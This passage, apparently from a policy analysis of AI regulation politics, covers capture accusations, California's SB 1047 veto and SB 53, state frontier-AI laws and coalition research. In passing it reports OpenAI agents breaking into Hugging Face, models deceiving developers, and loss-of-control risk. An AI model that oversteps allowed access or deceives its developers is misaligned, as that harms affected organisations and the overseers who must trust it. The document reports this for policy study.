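A grant to a think tank can compromise a witness, but campaign money also exposes members of Congress to accusations of capture, because a super PAC's advertisements can compromise their votes. Senator Chris Murphy wants Democrats to make an issue of the AI industry's political money, which invites voters to ask which members it helped. A member whom Public First supported faces the same question after voting for mandatory audits, even if no expert who testified for the audits ever received money from Anthropic.

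This kind of accusation comes closer to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a super PAC acts openly and with intent. It is still difficult to prove that a super PAC changed a policy, because super PACs usually support candidates who already agree with them. A member who votes for the super PAC's position may have held it before receiving any support.

Spending can also change votes without changing what anyone believes. In the earlier example, a member with a threshold of 30% and a belief of 42% votes for the audit rule. A member who fears a million-dollar campaign like the one against Bores may need to see the bill as much more urgent before taking that risk. If the threshold rises to 50%, the member votes no with the same belief, and the public might assume that the attacks on the expert had worked.

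Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing members in safe and competitive seats. Both groups hear the same accusations, but a member with a comfortable majority has less to fear from a super PAC. If only members in competitive seats abandon AI bills, fear of super PAC spending is the likelier cause. In districts where one party always wins, the comparison should use the primary, where Leading the Future attacked Bores.

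## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024, before super PACs took up the subject, California's legislature voted on SB 1047, a major AI safety bill, while supporters and opponents accused each other of speaking for their funders. The public record includes staff analyses, committee transcripts, vote counts and a veto message, so outsiders can check whether anyone in office mentioned this funding at each stage. A year later the same governor signed a successor bill, so outsiders can also test the reasons he gave for the veto.

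### The bill, its sponsors and its opponents

Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The leading models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups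 and academics.

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help to develop it and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety;
- Encode Justice, a youth group that later became Encode;
- Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that worries about concentrated markets.

The Assembly analysis lists 39 supporters and 19 opponents. The supporters included Redwood Research, several student AI safety groups and the state council of a large service workers' union. Most of the opponents were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Flasher Barricade Association. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. The list does not name either side's funders, so members could not have learned from it that Redwood and one of the bill's sponsors shared a major donor.

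### The charges against the sponsors

Pirate Wires published the most detailed accusation on 17 July 2024. It cited the roughly $10 million that the Center for AI Safety had received from Open Philanthropy, then focused on the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks. The day before, Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded, had announced its first products, which were tools for testing and protecting AI models. Pirate Wires argued that the Action Fund had written SB 1047 "in all but name" and that Hendrycks stood to profit from the market the bill would create by requiring outside audits.

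The evidence that the Action Fund wrote the bill is mixed. Nathan Calvin, then the fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast that Wiener approached the sponsors for help developing an outline, and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Wiener told legislators that he had turned down several things people in the AI field wanted, including a government licence for powerful models and automatic liability for any harm they caused. Sponsors clearly shaped the bill, as sponsors in California usually do, but it was weaker than many safety advocates wanted.

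The history of the audit requirement doesn't fit the accusation well. In the spring the bill only suggested audits "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute asked for compulsory or state-run audits, arguing that a developer's "ulterior motives" could otherwise compromise safety checks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the staff of the state Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted the request and said that Wiener might consider it. In June the Assembly committee's amendments made audits by accredited firms compulsory from 2028. The provision that mattered most to the Gray Swan charge therefore entered the bill through a committee, and the public record credits a different nonprofit with the idea, though Hendrycks's group may also have asked for it privately. A donor-funded group's advice clearly did reach the bill, but the group gave its reasons in writing and members could judge them.

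Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether a company had followed its own plan, as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan did not intend to offer them. Pirate Wires responded with the fair point that companies would need testing tools like Gray Swan's before there was anything to audit. Hendrycks then gave up his equity, which removed the most specific part of the charge. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources from the same side, valued the equity at about $20 million, though any price for shares in such a young company is partly guesswork.

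It did not affect the grants. Some critics attacked those with the slogan "AI Doom's billionaire donors", which did not concern any provision of the bill and which a sponsor could have answered only by closing down. It also did not affect Hendrycks's role as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which drew less attention. Musk endorsed the bill, and since xAI competes with OpenAI, an opponent could have asked whether he hoped the law would hurt a rival, though xAI would have had to obey the law too.

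Opponents, including the technology trade group Chamber of Progress in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, also argued that the bill gave the biggest companies an unfair advantage over startups. The charge had some basis, since the bill's threshold could have caught a well-funded newcomer. But three of the companies that would supposedly gain were trying to stop the bill. Astral Codex Ten complained that people kept calling it a plot by big AI companies even after those companies came out against it.

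### The charges against the opponents

Supporters of the bill, in turn, pointed to its opponents' financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, two of the loudest critics, invest in AI startups. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune that the bill's shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI. According to a complaint quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the article did not mention that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup with Andreessen Horowitz's backing. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited Li as California's top AI academic in opposing the bill.

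On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California, with Zoe Lofgren signing first, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Those are real conflicts of interest. But in a separate letter Lofgren had objected that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She and five colleagues from both parties had made much the same point to NIST eight months earlier, in a dispute where Google had no obvious stake. Her doubts about the field may have been both sincere and welcome to her donors.

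Ro Khanna also signed the letter. Two years later he told reporters that people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe, so either his view of the industry had changed or he had never thought of SB 1047 as a test of it.

Astral Codex Ten also speculated, without offering evidence, that Pelosi took her position because of her investments or because she wanted to keep Wiener from competing with her daughter for her seat. Safety advocates reasonably object when their opponents argue this way.

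#### False claims about the text

Legislators could check many of the opponents' claims against the bill without knowing who paid anyone. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) checked four of those claims this way.

| Claim | What the bill provided | What legislators changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee that a model is safe | "Reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from certainty | Lowered the standard to "reasonable care" |
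| Programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury, which requires a knowing lie | Replaced perjury with civil penalties |
| The shutdown rule would end open-source AI | Shutdown of copies the developer controls, with one ambiguous phrase | Removed the ambiguity |
| Startups and academics would have to comply | Duties only above very high training costs | Had already added the cost threshold |

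Li's claim about open source is the hardest to judge. By the time she made it, an amendment had limited the shutdown duty to copies under a developer's control. But the drafting was untidy, and another phrase still referred to "a covered model" with no such limit, so her reading was defensible. She also had an interest that readers deserved to know about.

Brookings has hosted Horizon fellows, but that matters little here because its commentary compares quotations with a public text rather than making a forecast that readers would have to trust. The commentary suggests that misreadings of the bill did more to change it than anything said about donors, because legislators weakened or rewrote provisions in response to the first three claims. Some of these changes were improvements, such as the "reasonable care" standard, which courts have long experience applying.

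### What committee members asked

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June 2024. No member asked any witness about funding, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, asked what harm waiting would do, whether the state could hire enough experts, and how long safety tests took. Josh Hoover, a Republican, asked opponents what a better balance would be. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked why companies that would have to meet stricter European rules objected to California's. The Chamber of Commerce's witness answered that there had been no time to compare the two.

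Wiener called on Chris Painter of METR to answer Irwin's question about tests. Painter, who would testify to the U.S. Senate two years later, said that METR took no position on legislation. He estimated that the tests took a few weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars, a small percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. METR also does work that such a law would encourage, but nobody applied the Gray Swan argument to it.

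The Assembly Judiciary Committee took up the bill two weeks later. Its chair, Ash Kalra, and a Democratic colleague, Damon Connolly, noted that large companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required. Connolly asked the opponents whether they had signed those promises. That was about as close as any member came to asking about motive. The main Republican questioner, Joe Patterson, worried that the penalties might drive investment away. Wiener had been calling the bill "light touch", and Patterson said nobody else had described it to him that way.

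The same committee had discussed hidden funders earlier that morning. Its first bill was meant to help affordable housing developers recover costs from anonymous groups that sue to block them. Kalra complained of "shadow groups" and said it took some digging to learn who was behind the opposition to certain housing projects, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). So the members were willing to talk about concealed money, but they may have seen no need to with SB 1047 because its sponsors had given their names.

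Hendrycks testified that day and described his research, including a test he had built with the data company Scale AI. However, he did not disclose his interest in Gray Swan, which had not yet launched publicly. The opposing academic, Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, told members that he had co-founded four companies, three of which sell AI in some form. Members still questioned him respectfully and at some length. Hendrycks would have lost little by disclosing Gray Swan, and Pirate Wires would have had a much weaker story.

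Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told the committee that opponents had undermined the group's credibility, threatened its people and questioned its legitimacy. No member pursued this, and there was little time to do so because each main witness had only about two minutes to speak.

#### Motive in the staff analyses

The motives discussed in the written analyses are those of AI companies. The Assembly analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, saying the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Senate analysis mentions capture in connection with CalCompute, quoting the Future of Life Institute's warning that private donations to the cluster, probably from the companies under regulation, could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture".

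Chamber of Progress had written that the bill addressed imagined threats with "no basis in reality". Senate staff answered with Altman's 2023 testimony on the need for safety testing, and with the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed. The choice was shrewd because a legislator who thought donors had paid for Hendrycks's opinion could still accept a warning from executives whose companies' trade groups opposed the bill. This evidence was not wholly independent of the bill's sponsors, even though the executives signed the statement themselves, because the Center for AI Safety had organised it.

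### Two chambers and a governor

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In August, after the Gray Swan story and the letter from members of Congress, the Assembly passed an amended version by 49 to 15 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 9. Those are Astral Codex Ten's figures, and other counts differ by a vote. A bill like this one needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so it got eight more than it needed in each chamber.

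The accusations did not defeat the bill in the legislature, but they may have lost it some votes. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though the text had become milder. Sixteen of the 80 Assembly members did not vote on it, which has the same effect as voting no and requires no explanation. Industry lobbying, the congressional letter and the attacks on the sponsors all came in the same weeks, so it is impossible to tell from the vote totals how much effect each had.

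The August amendments are better evidence of whose complaints influenced the bill. Legislators dropped the proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. They also limited the attorney general to suing after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, which had been Anthropic's main request. Anthropic got most of what it asked for, according to Obsolete, although legislators refused to make auditors optional. The audits would have been an obvious cut if many members had believed that the bill was a scheme to create customers for Gray Swan. Hendrycks's decision to give up his shares may have helped keep them in the bill.

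#### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gives three main reasons. The bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous. It applied strict standards even to models that were not used in risky settings. It also lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems were developing. Newsom called the bill well-intentioned and agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He did not mention either side's funding.

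Senator Scott Wiener answered that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blog Astral Codex Ten argued that the stated reasons were a pretence and pointed instead to the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to fight the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, had rallied the technology industry against the recall, and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Newsom also had little to fear from voters if he signed, since Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

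This is a conflict of interest and a plausible motive, but not proof, because nobody has shown that Newsom would have signed without Conway's lobbying. Patterson had said in July that the governor seemed to want a hands-off approach to AI, so the reluctance was public before the bill reached Newsom's desk. At least one of Newsom's stated reasons also had real supporters. The Chamber of Commerce had argued all year that the state should regulate risky uses rather than the technology, and Newsom had just signed more than a dozen bills about particular risks.

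Newsom said even less in his veto message about the accusations against safety advocates. If he thought billionaires were behind the bill, saying so might have been popular. But his own donors were lobbying for a veto, so he had good reason not to bring up donors.

### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with Li and other experts on safeguards (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li went on to lead a working group on frontier models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean who had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft.

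Supporters of SB 1047 saw Li's appointment as a reward for an opponent. Their complaint was reasonable, because the governor had replaced advice from a group backed by a philanthropic donor with advice from a professor whose startup was backed by a venture investor. A kinder reading is that Newsom needed an adviser whom skeptical technology companies and investors already trusted.

The group's final report, published in June 2025, was awkward for anyone who thought the safety camp had invented catastrophic risk. It said that evidence had grown, even since a draft in March, that AI models could help novices with biological and other weapons and that developers could lose control of the models. It relied partly on the companies' own test results. Because Li helped lead the group, this finding is closer to a statement against interest than it would have been from Hendrycks. However, the report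 endorsed no particular bill, so it conceded less than it might have.

Senator Scott Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around the report, and it answered most of the complaints about SB 1047. His office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* says that SB 53 enacts the group's recommendations and quotes supporters from universities and startups. The bill requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, report critical incidents within 15 days, and disclose cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. It also bars them from punishing employees who reveal serious dangers.

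| Complaint in 2024 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded groups wrote it | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was a sponsor | Recommendations from experts the governor chose; the centre was not a sponsor |
| A sponsor could profit from audits | Yearly outside audits | No required audits |
| It would burden startups | Threshold based on computing power and training cost | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue as well |
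| Developers would pay for other people's misuse | Lawsuits by the attorney general over catastrophic harm | No new liability for harm |
| The science was not ready | Committee analyses and the sponsors' experts | A report the governor had commissioned |

The sponsors changed less than it appears. Encode and Economic Security California Action stayed, and a new group, the Secure AI Project, joined them. Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, now worked for Encode. A critic focused on people and networks could have made much the same charge in 2025, but the academic report made that harder because the case for the bill no longer depended on who its sponsors were.

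Accusations continued anyway. Calvin did not speak publicly about OpenAI's subpoena, or the company's suspicion that Musk was behind Encode, until after Newsom had signed the bill. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture about two weeks after the signing, so opponents could make little use of either accusation before the bill was signed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had passed an earlier version by 10 votes to 0, according to its own later analysis, and the bill was then changed further to meet objections.

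Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 ignores small models even more completely than SB 1047 did, and it too applies regardless of how people use a model. Two of his three reasons for the veto therefore applied equally to a bill he was willing to sign, and only the third, his demand for evidence, had been met.

#### Why the second bill succeeded

The expert report is one explanation. Another is that SB 53 required much less of developers. SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and under the June 2024 version a first violation could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent building the model, or at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they are doing. Wiener told the privacy committee in 2024 that he thought the fundamental objection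 to SB 1047 was liability, and SB 53 does not include the kind of liability that companies had feared.

Anthropic had given the amended SB 1047 only guarded support, but it endorsed SB 53. The backing of at least one frontier developer meant Newsom could sign the bill without seeming to side against the whole industry.

All of these changes happened together, so comparing California's two bills cannot show how much the change of experts mattered. The advisers became more acceptable to industry, but the bill also became less costly for it. If the working group had recommended SB 1047's release ban and liability, and Newsom had signed a bill containing them, that would have been strong evidence that who gives the advice matters, because the contents would have stayed the same.

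### New York and Illinois

The Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, Alex Bores, is a computer scientist who could explain the bill himself, so opponents had less to gain from discrediting an outside expert. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The Paypers, a payments industry publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that from January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

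By the time Hochul signed the law, the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, had already chosen Bores as its first target in his race for Congress. The campaign did not stop the law, but it may have led her to prefer a version the industry could accept. The signed text is also consistent with her simply wanting New York's rules to match California's.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. The audit requirement had exposed Hendrycks to the charge of profiteering, and California had left it out of SB 53.

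Whatever critics said about the Illinois bill's supporters, it didn't keep audits out. Since 2024, two large states had passed frontier laws, so Illinois could present its own as an addition to familiar rules rather than an experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic were also asking for regulation. In the month the governor signed, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though legislators had probably voted before they knew. Legislators who can point to other states' laws and the companies' own requests have less need to decide whether a particular nonprofit is trustworthy.

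The question of who pays for the audits will also revive the argument about Gray Swan. Safety advocates already distrust auditors whom developers choose and pay. If donors subsidise nonprofit auditors instead, the companies' defenders will say that the billionaires who funded the warnings about AI are also funding the audits.

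## How accused groups try to regain trust

A group accused of speaking for its funders can deny it, but a group that did speak for them could deny it just as easily. The accused group can also change something that legislators can check, such as its funding, its witnesses or its allies. Safety advocates and AI companies have tried all of these. Political scientists have studied the use of allies most closely.

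### Advocacy coalitions and the devil shift

In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Sabatier began to develop the advocacy coalition framework, a theory of why policy disputes can last for decades. An advocacy coalition is a set of people and groups who share policy beliefs and act together over years. Its members can include legislators, officials, journalists, researchers and lobbyists. Sabatier sorted their beliefs into three levels. Basic values, such as how far to trust markets, almost never change. Beliefs about one policy area, such as whether AI companies can police themselves, change rarely, and usually after a shock from outside the dispute. Views on details, such as the revenue threshold for a rule, change fairly easily.

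If the framework is right, neither accusations of capture nor answers to them should have much effect on legislators who already belong to a coalition. An event like the breach of Hugging Face could affect these legislators more. Remedies for mistrust would matter mostly to members who have not picked a side on AI policy, and the disagreements among Republicans in 2026 suggest that there were still many of them.

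In *The Devil Shift* (1987), Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin described people's tendency to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which makes such disputes worse. The researchers found this tendency among people who had fought over land use at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada.

A student's blog post, *according to my professor anyway* (2008), explains one way people can come to distrust their opponents. People shown a list of ten statements against their position will later say it had seven or eight. Because they overlook some of the other side's evidence and underrate the rest, anyone who argues confidently from it seems to be exaggerating or lying. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, by Chambers, Baron and Inman, reports a related error in two studies, one on abortion and one on national politics. Partisans overestimated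 how much they disagreed with their opponents, especially about the values that mattered most to them.

Both camps in the AI dispute show signs of the devil shift. On the industry's side, most of the money in the Bull Moose Project's total for the safety donors went to causes other than AI and politics. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state rules that had begun before the company existed. OpenAI subpoenaed its critics because it suspected that Elon Musk was behind them.

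On the safety side, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #14* accused OpenAI of "paranoia" and "bad faith lobbying" over SB 53. OpenAI had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a parallel code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Mowshowitz read this as asking California to "abdicate its responsibilities entirely". But a company facing three similar sets of duties has an ordinary reason to want compliance with one to count for all. Mowshowitz could still be right about the effect, since a federal agreement might demand much less than the state's law.

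Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave before the 2026 midterms to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The donors include Anthropic, so part of the money was on the side of safety advocates, who could easily mistake the total for the size of their opposition.

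Some suspicions are accurate, however, and nobody seems to have measured the devil shift in AI policy. Researchers could ask staff on each side to estimate the other side's budget, its number of lobbyists and the share of its experts who would say the same thing unpaid. They could check the first two estimates against public records, and the third against what the experts say in confidence.

The devil shift also limits what a remedy can achieve, because a committed accuser will see a concession as a tactic. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the board of its nonprofit foundation. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* said this looked like "a PR move". The site had a fair argument, because an agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the deadline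 was about six weeks away. But OpenAI could have met that requirement by appointing someone far less worried about AI, and the site gave it little credit for choosing Christiano.

### What unlikely allies add

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) is about groups that represented poor Americans in the years before the 1996 welfare reform. Phinney argues that these groups made up for having little money by lobbying with very different partners, which let them pool resources and pass information to legislators. The book closely studies one policy fight, so it is better evidence of how such alliances work than of how often they succeed.

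Geoff Lorenz, another political scientist, studied more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 and the groups that publicly took sides on them. Lorenz describes the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committee chairs were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes, especially when the two parties shared control of the government. Large coalitions did somewhat worse than small ones, other things being equal, and supporters' campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Lorenz thinks chairs have little time and treat varied support as a sign that a bill can get through the later stages.

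The data cover only about a fifth of the bills introduced and overrepresent prominent ones. Causation may also run the other way, because varied groups may prefer to endorse a bill that already looks likely to advance.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that joined different kinds of interest, such as businesses and charities, got what they wanted more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that attracted few. Junk's explanation is that politicians fear a backlash if they act on a prominent issue without broad support, while on a less prominent one the effort of keeping unlike partners together brings little in return.

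The third large study, Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), covers comments that organisations signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies from 2005 to 2015. Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each comment's wording reappeared in the final rule. Agencies borrowed more wording from coalitions that mixed types of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group. They did not borrow more from coalitions that mixed Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups, or from those with business members or more money.

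Dwidar told Niskanen Center podcast host Grossmann that coalitions also had more influence on rules that few people were watching. This does not contradict Junk, who asked whether variety helps a coalition on issues that get little attention, not whether coalitions in general do well on them.

Two smaller studies bear on which allies an accused group should seek. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues studied California climate bills from 2001 to 2020 and found that letters from small groups that seldom lobby made a bill more likely to pass its committee, particularly if the groups differed from each other. In an experiment reported in *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (LaPira 2013), congressional staff chose which health issues to prioritise and favoured those that a credible coalition backed. Evidence-based arguments also helped, but only among staff who decided by ruling options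 out instead of weighing everything together.

These results suggest that an AI audit bill gains little from a tenth endorsement by a group that Coefficient Giving funds and more from its first endorsement by a hospital association. Republican partners might help the bill in Congress, but Dwidar's results give no reason to expect them to help when an agency writes the detailed rules. The results concern bills and rules, and an accused expert may gain less than the bill does. A member of Congress could support an audit requirement because nurses and bankers want it and still ignore everything the expert says.

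### Changing where the money comes from

#### Publishing donors

An organisation that publishes its donor list may lose a few donors who fear harassment, but accusers can no longer call its funding secret. Once most groups publish their lists, withholding one becomes a little more suspicious, because groups with unremarkable donors have the least reason to do so. Still, a group that withholds its list may only be protecting someone.

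Publishing a list of funders helps little at a hearing, where few members will have it in front of them. A group's allies can also undercut its disclosure. Safety advocates who criticise dark money, for instance, have an awkward example of it on their own side in Public First Action.

#### Refusing payment from the companies

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. METR gives up income that commercial auditors would collect, but the policy shows legislators that no developer can reward a lenient report with a larger fee.

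The drawback of refusing developers' fees is that the money has to come from donors, who may be fewer than the clients would have been. Suppose an evaluator needs $10 million a year. If five developers each paid $2 million, a harsh report on one would put 20% of its income at risk. If a single philanthropist paid $9 million, displeasing that person would put 90% at risk. Fees are still the more direct conflict, because the company paying them is the one under examination, but refusing them does not make an evaluator financially secure.

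An evaluator that refuses fees still needs the company's permission to test. The company can withdraw access, as a donor can decline to renew a grant, or allow it only on narrow terms, as OpenAI reportedly did after the Hugging Face breach. A conflict-of-interest policy that covers only payment therefore misses much of the problem. A fuller policy would also cover shares (Dan Hendrycks had to give up his in Gray Swan), computing credits, job offers from the companies and the right to publish findings without their approval.

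#### Finding more donors

Widening the donor base is slow. If one foundation provides $9 million of a think tank's $10 million budget, the think tank must raise another $8 million elsewhere to cut that foundation's share to half, or turn down $8 million of the grant and shrink to $2 million. METR broadened its funding somewhat by raising money through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from many philanthropists. Having several donors can free a group from dependence on any one of them, but if they all share the same worries about AI, a critic could still say that they chose the group for its opinions.

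The largest new sources of money for safety groups have worse conflicts of interest than Moskovitz's. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that the foundation held about $130 billion in assets and shared all but one of its board members with the company. After Christiano's appointment, two of its 11 directors sat only on the foundation's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". A safety group that replaced Moskovitz's money with money from the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's founders would have more varied donors, but it would find the charge of capture harder to answer.

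### Witnesses with less to gain

#### Experts whom no AI donor funds

A safety group can also suggest that a committee hear from someone else. Two witnesses at Senator Hawley's hearing, the law professor Ohm and Gaudette from the industrial security firm, came from outside the AI safety nonprofits. A group that recommends others gives up its own chance to testify and some control over the message. Committee members are also limited in what they can learn, because few people outside the companies and the funded nonprofits have tested frontier models.

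If the accused group picks the substitute witness, it recreates the selection problem that donors cause, even though the witness has no grant. The remedy works better if committee staff choose the substitute.

#### People who leave the companies

Former employees like Kokotajlo and Saunders know things that outsiders do not, and some have given up a lot to be able to talk about them. That sacrifice is a large part of what makes them convincing, because only people with strong convictions will speak out when they have so much to lose. If the law protected whistleblowers' jobs and shares, as safety advocates want, more would come forward, including some with weaker evidence or a grudge. Legislators would learn more in total, but sacrifice would give them less reason to believe any one witness.

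Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date. An engineer who left two years ago cannot describe this year's models, and may now work for a nonprofit funded by safety donors, which revives the original accusation of capture.

#### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) while still in their jobs. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it came out (Stan, 2026), and its website later listed 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. They said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research.

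It is hard to argue that a philanthropist bought the signatures of 1,171 well-paid engineers and executives, but some of them risked more by signing than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a call for slower development that summer, so their employees risked little by agreeing, and a junior researcher might have found it awkward to refuse when the chief scientist had signed. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected to such restrictions, so the signature of Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, is better evidence of conviction than most of the others.

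The letter does much less to answer the second accusation. Many signatories own shares in the companies that a coordinated pace might protect, and a senator who suspects a cartel could read the letter as a request for one. The letter's wording is also milder than the coverage of it. ABC7 Los Angeles ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but the signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary. Some wanted more, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a comment, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote only of "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A legislator therefore cannot tell from the list of names how many insiders favour slowing down now.

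### Alliances with other movements

Safety advocates have found unlikely partners. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Labour unions later joined the institute's declaration on accountability.

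The fight over the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is the best evidence that a broad coalition matters. Safety advocates opposed the ban in 2025, as did Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties, child-safety groups, musicians and Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, with exceptions for laws protecting children's safety and artists' voices and likenesses. She dropped the deal after her allies objected, and the Senate then removed the ban almost unanimously.

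It would have been absurd to call the opposition to the ban a front for effective altruists, since it included governors and musicians. The ban was a prominent issue that drew many lobbyists, and Junk found that a varied coalition helps on such issues. But the governors were defending their own powers and the musicians their livelihoods, so the ban might have failed without any safety advocates. The near-unanimous vote against it also makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because senators had little reason to support the ban once it was sure to lose.

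Safety advocates give up some control over what they ask for when they join such alliances. Unions want protection for jobs, parents want the right to sue, and many populist conservatives distrust the international agreements that safety advocates think necessary. Partners can agree to oppose a ban much more easily than they can agree on the text of a law. Mixed membership can also strengthen a coalition. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may put more into a coalition that spans the parties if they take its bipartisan membership as a sign that it will win.

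Accusers are likely to ask next whether safety donors fund the new partners. If a church group or a union takes a grant from Coefficient Giving and then endorses an audit bill, its members may be sincere, but the endorsement no longer shows that someone outside the donors' network reached the same conclusion. Advocates who seek allies to gain credibility should probably avoid funding them, even though small groups often need the money to take part.

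### How companies answer the same charge

#### Asking for rules that would bind them

AI companies can try to prove their good faith by supporting laws that would restrict them. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require online services to protect minors. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, responded warily in *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), welcoming the momentum but saying that parents and advocates were the ones to listen to.

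Legislators may compare what a company requests with what its leaders pay for. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI was courting state laws, an approach its top strategist called "reverse federalism", while a super PAC that its president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund was trying to override state AI laws. A month later, Rozen (2026) found a similar mismatch over federal rules in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*. Brockman had signed the White House's voluntary safety agreement and OpenAI's executives were calling for federal legislation, while the group he funds was spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions.

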